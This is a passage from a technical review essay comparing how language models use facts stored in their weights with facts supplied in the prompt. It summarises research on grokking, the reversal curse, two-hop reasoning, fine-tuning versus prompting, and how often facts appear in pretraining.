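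Wang and colleagues' main dataset had 2,000 entities with 20 atomic facts each, or 40,000 in all. The model trained on every atomic fact, but they used only 95% of them, or 38,000, to derive the inferred facts in training. They added an average of 7.2 inferred facts for each of these 38,000, about 274,000 in total, and saved further combinations for testing.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model's accuracy was over 99% on the training data but had never exceeded 9.2% on the unseen combinations. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after about 50 times as many steps, accuracy on the unseen combinations was close to 100%. This delayed improvement is an example of grokking. Each step used 512 examples, so the model had seen each statement about 23 times by the time it had memorised the data, and more than 1,100 times by the end.

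Grokking was faster when the training data included more inferred facts for each atomic fact. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding more entities at a constant ratio had no such effect, so the ratio mattered rather than the total number of facts.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much each method has to store. A model can memorise every statement separately, which in the main experiment means storing over 300,000 facts. Or it can learn to combine atomic facts, which means storing at most two copies of each, or 80,000 in total. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training slightly penalises large weights, which over time favours the method that stores less. Each extra inferred fact adds to what memorising has to store but hardly affects the other method. A stronger penalty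 on the weights also made grokking faster, as this explanation predicts.

The model needs two copies because it looks up the two facts in different layers. Wang and colleagues traced the computation by swapping parts of the model's internal state between inputs and checking whether the answer changed. The lower five layers looked up the festival's founder and passed "Ada" to the upper three, which looked up where Ada was born. The birthplace therefore has to be stored in the upper layers as well. Training stores it in the upper layers only if some inferred fact uses it as the second step.

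The model never stored that second copy of the facts that Wang and colleagues had kept out of every training combination. It could recall each of these facts, but its accuracy on combinations of them was still zero after two million training steps.

This result counts against the claim that models reason better from their weights. A model can recall two facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them in one forward pass, because it never used them that way in training. Facts in the prompt should not have this problem, since the model computes keys and values for their tokens in every layer. A chain of thought also avoids it, because once the model has written "Ada", the lower layers can look up the birthplace.

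The failure depends on the kind of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age, it grokked the task and also succeeded on facts that had never been part of a comparison in training. The model doesn't need one age to look up the other, so it can retrieve both at the same time in the lower layers and needs only one stored copy of each.

### Using the same layers again

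If the problem is that upper layers can't use facts stored in lower layers, one remedy is to have them share weights. Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their model share weights with the lower four, and the model slowly learned to combine the reserved facts.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied the remedy in more detail using recurrent-depth transformers, which run their input through a small stack of layers several times before producing a token. Kohli and colleagues used four layers and a dataset like Wang's. When the layers ran only once, the model was an ordinary transformer and failed on the reserved facts as before. It learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two runs, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as four layers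 run twice, never succeeded, so the benefit came from sharing the weights rather than from the extra computation.

The model first memorised the training data, then learned to combine facts that it had seen in other combinations. It could combine the reserved facts only after it had mastered this second step.

Repeating the layers also lengthened the chains a model could follow. In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues started with two-hop questions and added a hop whenever the model reached 95% accuracy. A model that ran its layers eight times learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more runs at test time than in training, it could answer questions of up to 24 hops. Another model, trained with a varying number of runs, needed over 1.3 million steps to learn four-hop chains but very few more to reach 19 hops, apparently because most of the effort went into finding the general procedure.

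But with too many runs, a model becomes less sure of the correct answer and eventually gets it wrong, particularly on long chains.

The failure to combine reserved facts is therefore a weakness of the standard transformer and isn't inherent to storing knowledge in the weights. Most current language models use the standard design, however, and Kohli and colleagues tested only invented facts in which each entity had its own token.

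### A search through thousands of comparisons

Wang and colleagues also compared a grokked transformer with models that had the same facts in their prompts. They wanted to show that knowledge in the weights allows "deep compression and integration of information", and they doubted that a long prompt or a search could match this.

The task was to compare two people's ages when neither age was in the data. Suppose the question is whether Ann is younger than Bea, and the data include these facts: Ann is younger than Carl, Carl is 30, Dora is 35, and Dora is younger than Bea. These four facts are enough to answer the question, but the question mentions neither Carl nor Dora, and nothing in the wording of the facts marks them as useful. Each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts, and each useful intermediary in more than 900. In this respect the task resembles the packing list for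 Skarrow.

The small transformer trained on 563,000 such facts about 20 attributes. The two commercial models received the facts about one attribute at a time, written as English sentences in random order. Gemini 1.5 Pro got either all of that attribute's roughly 28,000 facts or a selection of about 5,400 that was enough to answer the question. GPT-4 Turbo got only the selection, because its context was too short for the full set. There were three possible answers (younger, older or the same age), so chance accuracy was 33.3%.

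| Model | Where the facts were | Immediate answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked transformer | Weights | 99.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt, selected facts | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt, all facts | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompt, selected facts | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The commercial models were effectively guessing. Every score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 150. If the test had 150 questions, Gemini's best score was only six correct answers above chance. Its scores with a chain of thought were far below chance because it often declined to choose. With all the facts in the prompt, 70.7% of its responses concluded the question could not be decided. Many of the correct answers also relied on invented facts or faulty logic.

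Wang and colleagues prompted the grokked transformer for the ages that the data had left out, and it gave most of them correctly. The model had evidently worked out each hidden age during training from the dozens of comparisons that mentioned the person. To answer a question, it then only had to look up two ages and compare them, instead of searching through intermediaries.

This is the most striking result in favour of storing facts in the weights, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having them there rather than in the context. The small transformer was trained on more than half a million statements of this kind, most of them comparisons in the same form as the test questions. The commercial models were given the facts once, mixed with thousands of irrelevant ones. A closer comparison would also have tested them with only the four facts they needed in the context.

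Both commercial models also predate those that developers now train to reason at length before answering, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with a newer reasoning model. Gemini typically tried a few intermediaries in its chain of thought and then stopped, so more persistent reasoning might well help it succeed. Russin and colleagues' newer tests support this, since written reasoning usually helped models follow an unfamiliar order in the prompt. But those orders had only seven items, so a model could easily take in all the premises at once. An assistant that can run code might also solve Wang's task with a short program. The scores near 33% are therefore weak evidence about current models, though the 99.3% is still good evidence of what training can do.

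### From one closed world to ordinary pretraining

Most of these experiments favored knowledge stored in the weights, because the researchers trained a model repeatedly on a small world whose facts never changed. In contrast, pretraining covers a vast amount of varied text, much of which appears only once or a few times, and the model must also learn to handle prompts unlike anything it has read.

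The variety of the training data makes a large difference to what a model learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict such a sequence by recognising which training chain it comes from and recalling that chain's probabilities from the weights. Alternatively, it can count how often each state has followed the current one in the prompt, which also works for a chain it has never seen.

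Models trained on few chains memorised them and failed on new ones, while models trained on many learned to count. With an intermediate number of chains, the models first learned to count, but with further training they switched to memorising and could no longer handle new chains. Further training took away their ability to learn from the prompt, whereas it gave Wang's model the ability to combine facts in new ways.

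Russin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with 100 different orders of the same items. When all the orders were equally common in training, networks became good at reading new orders from the prompt but remembered the trained ones poorly. When a few orders made up most of the data, networks remembered the trained orders well but became poor at reading new ones. When the distribution was between these extremes, the same network did well on both. In ordinary text, some facts are repeated very often and most are rare, so large language models are plausibly in this middle range, and the ones Russin and colleagues tested behaved as if they were.

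Conflict between the orders mattered more than their number. Networks that learned up to ten orders lost more accuracy when the orders contradicted each other than when they covered separate items. This is a reason to train facts about the real world into the weights, since they mostly stay the same from one text to the next, and to put anything that varies between users or changes often, such as a ferry timetable, in the prompt.

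The closed-world results should therefore apply best to facts that ordinary text discusses at length. Besides a president's birth year, writers mention how old the president was at each election and which rivals were older. Those are inferred facts, and Wang's experiments suggest that a high ratio of them matters more than the number of facts a model has to learn. For an obscure fact the ratio may be close to zero. Kohli and colleagues make this point about their reserved facts, which they intended to represent rare knowledge that pretraining includes as plain text but never uses to answer a question. An ordinary transformer could recall such facts but not combine them without writing out the steps.

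When a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents, the documents usually state each fact only a few times and spell out few of its consequences. In several experiments under those conditions, large models generalised better from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning.

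## Fine-tuning compared with prompting in large models

### The reversal curse

A language model can learn a fact in training and then fail to recall it when a question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of the facts the name always came first, and in another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

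The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did well on questions that followed the order of the training data. It gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names, where an exact match is harder. On questions that reversed the order, it scored at most 0.1%. It hadn't learned the reverse at all, since it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

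Berglund and colleagues could not get models fine-tuned on "A is B" to infer "B is A". They varied the model's size and the training settings, switched to Llama, enlarged the dataset and rewrote the material as questions and answers. They also added other facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. None of this helped. Yet they report that a model such as GPT-4 infers "B is A" well when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure lies in retrieving the trained-in fact rather than in the logic.

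Real facts show a similar asymmetry. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though it needed only one correct answer in ten attempts. This evidence is weaker because they didn't know how often GPT-4's training data mentioned the parent first. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same gap. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact.

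Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Training on "A is B" may change how the model represents A, so that B becomes more probable after it. The update doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B, so it may leave the representation of B unchanged. A fair test of reversal has to use the correct inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid statement. The correct inverse of "Ada is Ben's mother" is "Ben is Ada's child".

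### Ways around the curse

The reversal curse depends on what a model has to predict during training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Gemma model on examples that each showed a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence. The model then correctly answered 45% of the reversed questions about Berglund's celebrities. Its accuracy fell to zero if the hidden words never included the answer to the reversed question. Even when reversal worked, the model seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries.

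Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the reversal curse without training on reversed facts. They added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data, and the share of reversals that a model with one billion weights got right rose from almost zero to about 50%.

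Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer, but a two-by-two table gives the idea. The rows stand for the person in the question and the columns for the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the Alice-to-Bob entry to 1, say, and the identity statements do the same for Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob. The last entry, *x*, links Bob to Alice. Gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For *x* up to 1, the square of that norm is

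*x*² − 2*x* + 5

which is smallest at *x* = 1, so the model gets the reverse link without training on it. Without the identity statements, the smallest norm leaves *x* at zero. The proof assumes that opposite relations such as "husband" and "wife" already have opposite representations. Ma and colleagues also count "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" as an identity statement, and that comes close to teaching the reverse.

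These remedies show that the curse isn't inherent to storing facts in weights. But each one changes the training, which isn't necessary when the fact is in the prompt.

### The same documents by either route

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They used documents containing several sets of invented facts, and either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on the documents or put them in its prompt. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, so the model never reasoned in writing.

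On the celebrity reversals, Gemini was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it preferred names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question. Its score therefore reflects this preference as well as a failure to infer, and might have been nearer to chance with better-matched wrong answers.

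The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words made the prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with made-up words, accuracy with prompting fell considerably. Even when the prompt contains all the facts, a model relies on its weights for some familiarity with the words.

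A third dataset contained 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Gemini had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy above chance, but prompting worked much better. Lampinen and colleagues think the fine-tuned model may have relied on association. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without deducing it. Relying on association in this way leads to invalid conclusions if the premises begin with "some".

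The largest dataset was closer to real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote up the facts as 2,200 short articles in varied styles. The prompt held only a random eighth of the articles, because more text made the model less accurate. The fine-tuned model had therefore seen more of the material.

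Prompting still did better overall, but by a smaller margin than on the celebrities. It was slightly better on reworded facts and clearly better on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning alone now beat chance on reversals, presumably because other facts pointed to the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and may therefore associate eagles with birds.

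The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else. For example, it might have to work out that a grud is warm-blooded after being told only that a grud is an abme. These questions required the most inference, and prompting was barely better than fine-tuning on them, with both doing poorly. Prompting's advantage was greatest on a simple reversal.

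Whether prompting or fine-tuning did better depended on the model and the number of examples. With a smaller version of Gemini, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. In a side experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting did better when there were few examples, but adding more hardly improved it, while fine-tuning kept improving. Lampinen and colleagues tested no other model family and no model trained to reason at length.

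### Training on written inferences

Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write out what followed from the training data and added its inferences to the fine-tuning set. In one version, they gave the model a single sentence, and it produced rewordings and reversals. In the other, they put the whole training set in the prompt, and the model listed what followed from one document given the rest.

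Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better than prompting on many of the other tests. It also improved the smaller Gemini. The likely reason is that the enlarged dataset contained explicit statements of conclusions that were only implicit in the original documents, so the fine-tuned model could recall them without searching a long prompt. This applies the precomputation argument, but the inferences are made in text before training instead of inside the weights during training.

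Splitting the enlarged documents into separate sentences helped further. If a document states a fact three times, the model can predict the third statement from the first two, so training on the third changes the weights very little. Russin and colleagues saw something similar when their network's prompt also contained the order it was learning.

Fine-tuning's better results are partly due to prompting, since a model with the facts in its prompt wrote the added inferences. The results also don't show that the fine-tuned model reasons more deeply, because if the added text contains the answer to a test question, the model only has to recall it. This method also requires choosing before training which inferences to write. Reversals are easy to foresee, but the text about Skarrow would help with the packing list only if the model writing it covered diabetic visitors.

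### Facts stored for the task at hand

In classic maze experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across. When the experimenters returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats went straight to what they needed. Psychologists call this latent learning. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models mostly lack it, because training shapes the weights for the task in the training data and not for other tasks the same data could support.

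Suppose a model is trained on a document that says Plato taught Aristotle. It can then answer "Who did Plato teach?" from its weights. It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the document is in its prompt. Without the document, it usually can't answer the second question, even though it has learned the fact.

To show that this goes beyond reversals, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training documents listed a codebook's replacements, and others used them to encode a string. For certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the list but never in an encoded string. The models could recite the whole list, and could encode those symbols if the list was in the prompt. Without the list, their accuracy at encoding those symbols was close to zero.

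Their reversal test was also stricter than Berglund's. The training data contained 20,000 invented facts and the reverses of all but 200 of them, yet the model couldn't reverse those 200 from its weights.

Lampinen and colleagues tested retrieval by putting a relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. Accuracy on both the reversals and the codebooks became very high. However, they guaranteed that the relevant document was included, which a real search can't do.

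But retrieval worked well only if some individual training documents had given the model practice in using one part of a document to complete another, for example by stating a fact in both directions. Without such documents, accuracy with retrieval was about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codebooks. The model's ability to use facts in a prompt flexibly therefore comes from a skill stored in its weights. This is close to Karpathy's view that pretraining should supply the skills and the prompt should supply the facts.

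Lampinen and colleagues also tested how much surrounding facts help. They made two versions of the category hierarchy, one where associations between facts often revealed the answer and one where they rarely did. When associations were strong, a transformer without retrieval did fairly well even on reversals. When they were weak, accuracy fell both with and without retrieval, and the benefit of retrieval was clearer but still modest. This supports their explanation of why Gemini could reverse some facts about the hierarchy but none about the isolated celebrities.

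### Joining two separately trained facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether large models can combine new facts learned from separate documents. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, with and without written steps. For the other 243, the models learned only the two separate facts. Each question appeared in 30 wordings.

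The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write a chain of thought, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama's immediate answers rose above chance when it learned the same two facts from one document instead of two, and also when both facts were in the prompt, even among ten unrelated pairs.

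The order of lookups in a network's layers doesn't fully explain the failure. Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each pair into Llama's lower layers and the second into higher ones, so that the lookups could happen in the right order, but the model still couldn't combine the facts.

Models did better when only one fact was new. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes name the language's creator directly. Accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, compared with about 65% when the question named the real entity, such as Scala. Preliminary experiments ruled out learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing as explanations for the difference between one new fact and two. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but in a form that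 isn't suited to looking up another fact.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found good evidence for this when the second fact comes from pretraining. Shi fine-tuned models on altered facts, such as a new citizenship for a person, and then asked questions that needed the new fact as an intermediate step, such as who is head of state in that person's country. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered about 30% of these questions correctly, compared with just over 50% when the same questions relied on the original facts. When asked for the head of state, the models sometimes named a country instead, such as "Japan".

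Shi then copied a model's internal representation of "Japan" into the place where the model processed the phrase "her country". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised one model's accuracy to about 55%, from 21–28% depending on how Shi had trained it. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output the new country but had left its representation of "her country" mostly unchanged.

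Adding a training term that corrects this representation raised accuracy on the original questions to between 62% and 71%. On Balesni's test with one invented fact, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, where the second fact limited accuracy to 67%. No one has yet shown that the method lets a model combine two new facts.

Shi's results also suggest that adding written inferences to the training text has limited benefit. CaKE, an existing method, fine-tunes a model on practice questions that another language model has written about each new fact. On questions that used the new fact as an intermediate step, CaKE did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It did better only on questions whose answers were already in its training text.

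Models can also fail in this way when the facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. A three-layer transformer they trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

### Learning an invented language

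Fine-tuning did better than prompting in a comparison that removed facts and meaning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented formal languages, which are sets of strings produced by fixed rules. For example, one rule might let a symbol become either "9 8 7" or "8 7". The researchers gave 18 open models, with up to 13 billion weights, sample strings from a language either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt.

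The models then had to tell valid strings from strings with a single error. Ghosh and colleagues checked whether a model gave the valid strings a higher probability and scored the result from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the averages for the six model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number of examples, although Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did almost as well with prompting.

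When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the rules between training and testing, fine-tuning and prompting performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. Prompting was worst when the strings consisted of tokens the models had rarely seen in pretraining, much as nonsense names had hurt Gemini's performance.

Recognising valid strings requires a feel for a pattern rather than a chain of inferences from stated facts. The result therefore supports the commenter who said that a prompt can teach a model the rules of chess but not how to play well. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could work out when the Skarrow clinic will run out of insulin.

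Ghosh and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Some tested the two methods on different models or with different numbers of examples. Others stopped fine-tuning after one to five passes through the data, whereas Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50. Too few passes may also have affected the results on Lampinen and colleagues' largest dataset. Gemini would have gone through the 2,200 articles only about seven times, even with the most training steps and the largest batches that their paper mentions.

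### Why the small transformers did better

The small transformers in the previous section could follow long paths and combine facts from their weights, while much larger models couldn't reverse a sentence. Differences in the training data explain much of this conflict. In the path-star experiment, the training data contained every link in both directions, so the model never had to reverse one by itself. The data also included most of the paths.

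The two-hop results agree even more closely. Wang and colleagues' grokked transformer never learned to combine the facts they had reserved. Balesni's test facts were like those reserved facts, because each belonged to a single pair and training never included the question that joined the two facts. The small transformer and the large models failed under the same condition. This may also be why it helps when one of the two facts comes from pretraining. Ordinary text often uses a well-known fact as one step in a longer statement, but nobody has tested this explanation.

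| Condition | Small transformers that succeeded | Fine-tuned large models | Tested as a cause of the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per fact | More than 1,000 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment | About 300 for the smallest GPT-3 of Berglund and colleagues and 280 in ordinary fine-tuning by Shi | Partly. More passes did not explain the two-hop failure, but none of these studies trained a large model for as long as grokking took. |
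| Variety of wording | One fixed format | 30 wordings per fact in the reversal and fully invented two-hop experiments | Yes. Rewording without changing the order did not help with reversals. |
| Surrounding structure | About seven inferred facts for each basic fact used in combinations | Isolated celebrities, or one two-hop question for every two basic facts | In small transformers, yes. In large models, only by comparing datasets that also differ in other ways. |
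| Written reasoning | Usually not allowed | Allowed in one condition by Balesni and colleagues | Yes for two-hop questions, where it restored good accuracy. Not for reversals. |

Surrounding structure is the best-supported explanation for why the small transformers did better. Raising the number of inferred facts per basic fact sped up grokking, and strong associations helped the small transformers in the latent-learning experiments. Lampinen's added inferences also give a large model this structure, but they may give it the answers too. Variety of wording can't explain the difference, because the small transformers had less of it. Repetition alone can't either, since very long training didn't help with Wang and colleagues' reserved facts.

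A direct test would fine-tune a large model on invented basic facts, along with many inferred facts for each one, then ask about combinations of the basic facts that are not in the training data. A second copy of the model would get the same basic facts in its prompt, and both would answer with and without written reasoning steps.

Writing out intermediate steps would probably close most of the gap on two-hop questions, as it did for Balesni and colleagues. It may help less with reversals, because a model can't write down a name it can't recall from the question. The model could list the people it has learned about and check each one in the forward direction, which might work for 30 invented people but not for everyone mentioned in its pretraining data.

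## How often a fact was seen in pretraining

A famous fact can appear far more often in pretraining than the invented facts did in the fine-tuning experiments. If models reason more deeply with facts stored in their weights than with retrieved ones, the effect should be clearest for famous facts. But frequent exposure might only improve recall, leaving a model no better at working out what follows from a fact.

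### Repetition without variety

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied exposure using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on questions about the other half, for whom the models had seen only biographies.

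In the simplest version, each person had a single biography. After 540 passes through the data, a model with 124 million weights could complete the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates, answering 33% correctly, because the date always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights also failed, even after 1,350 passes.

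Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in random order. The same small model, trained with the same settings, answered 96.6% of the test questions correctly, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than more training.

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to read the six facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from the date, city and university before it, which are missing from a question that contains only the person's name. After training on five shuffled biographies, the classifier could identify nearly every fact as soon as the model had read the name.

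Varying the sentence order helped more than varying the wording. Five rewordings in the same order raised accuracy to 41%, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences raised it to 70%. This may partly explain Morris's result with the 3M report, which his model had learned in a single order.

### One more step

*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), a companion study by the same researchers, tested whether a model can reason with facts it recalls well. The model had learned from five shuffled biographies of each person and could recall almost every birth date and 98% of majors. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions that needed one step beyond recall, such as whether someone's birth month was an even number. Other questions used an arbitrary "luckiness" score for each of the 100 majors, which the model had to learn from the training questions.

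They compared the model's immediate answers with those it gave after first writing down the relevant facts, such as "October". As before, they tested the model by asking it about people who did not appear in the training questions.

| Question | People available for training questions | Guessing | Immediate answer | Answer after writing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
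| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two birth months is later? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two majors is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is one major? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model needed thousands of examples to answer immediately whether a month counts as even, though a few dozen should be enough to cover all twelve months. Its immediate answers about which of two majors is luckier stayed close to chance, even in a larger version of the experiment with 2.5 million training examples. Practice at writing the facts first didn't help the model when it had to answer without writing them.

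The model could recall a person's full birth date but often not the year alone, because the training text always gave the month and day first. When given the facts and asked for the person's name, it almost always failed, which is another example of the reversal curse.

GPT-4 had the same weakness with real people. It gave the correct birth date for 99% of about 4,800 people with Wikipedia biographies. But when Allen-Zhu and Li asked for a short yes or no on whether a person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. It could say whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing down the sum. So GPT-4 reasoned better with numbers in its prompt than with dates in its weights, although the test on the dates was simpler. This is the opposite of what the claim under test predicts.

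The 2025 edition of Part 3.2 reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B failed on the same examples in October 2024, as did Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 later. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the limitation may be inherent in generative language models and hard to overcome by making them larger. More recent results, discussed below, suggest this is too pessimistic.

### Counting facts in real training data

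Researchers can count how often a fact appears in ordinary pretraining when the data are public, but they can't control it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted facts from 25 relations, such as a country and its capital, with more than 10,000 names in all. They studied OLMo models with one billion and seven billion weights, and GPT-J, which has six billion. For the OLMo models they counted how often both names in a fact appeared in the same training sequence, and for GPT-J, in the same document.

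They wanted to know when a model represents a relation linearly. Let **s** be the list of numbers that represents the subject (say, France) in a middle layer, and **o** the final state from which the model produces the answer (Paris). For some relations,

**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

with the same matrix *W* and the same list **b** for nearly every subject. One simple calculation then leads from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. To test whether the model really relies on this calculation, Merullo and colleagues used it to edit the model's representation of a subject. For example, they tried to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They considered a relation almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits worked.

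Relations consistently reached this level once their pairs of names had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the larger OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo. Whether the pairs appeared early or late in the OLMo models' training made no difference. Larger models may need fewer exposures, though Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this.

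These numbers are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show how many exposures a single fact needs. Models can also recall facts that appear much less often. After seeing five worked examples, the larger OLMo gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Only 44% of the edits worked for that relation. A linear representation might make a fact easier to use in further reasoning, but these experiments measured only recall.

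### Recognising a fact before producing it

Exposure to a fact affects a model's ability to recognize it earlier than its ability to recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and wrote ten sentences for each. They fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), ranging from 3 to 14 billion weights. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could supply the missing part of a fact and whether they could judge if a proposed answer was correct.

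Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points, a model verified facts well above chance but produced almost none of the answers. More training usually closed this gap, except in the smaller Phi-4, where it remained to the end. The training error did not show when the gap opened or closed.

When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the invented facts but could still verify them fairly well. When the researchers replaced a fact's answer in the training sentences, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. This is another reason to put a ferry timetable in the prompt, where a new version can replace the old one.

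They found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that these had high, medium and low coverage on the web, respectively. For well-covered and recent events, the models were good at both producing and verifying answers. With less coverage, they could often verify an answer that they couldn't produce, and with very little they could do neither. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

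Verification relies partly on the prompt, because the question supplies a candidate answer for the model to compare with what it has stored. A fact stored too weakly for the model to produce can therefore still affect how it judges the candidate. Closed-book questions that ask for a name or number miss this kind of knowledge.

### Chains of well-known facts

Testing whether models can reason implicitly over real facts is hard, because they can often answer without reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands might answer "Paris" because the Eiffel Tower and Paris are often mentioned together, without identifying France. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) avoided this problem by combining unrelated facts. For example, one question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla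 died. A training text is unlikely to contain that combination.

Each type of question had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and Greenblatt applied the same rule to the intermediate results. The questions also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model could treat that as another name for Andrew Johnson and skip a step. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures.

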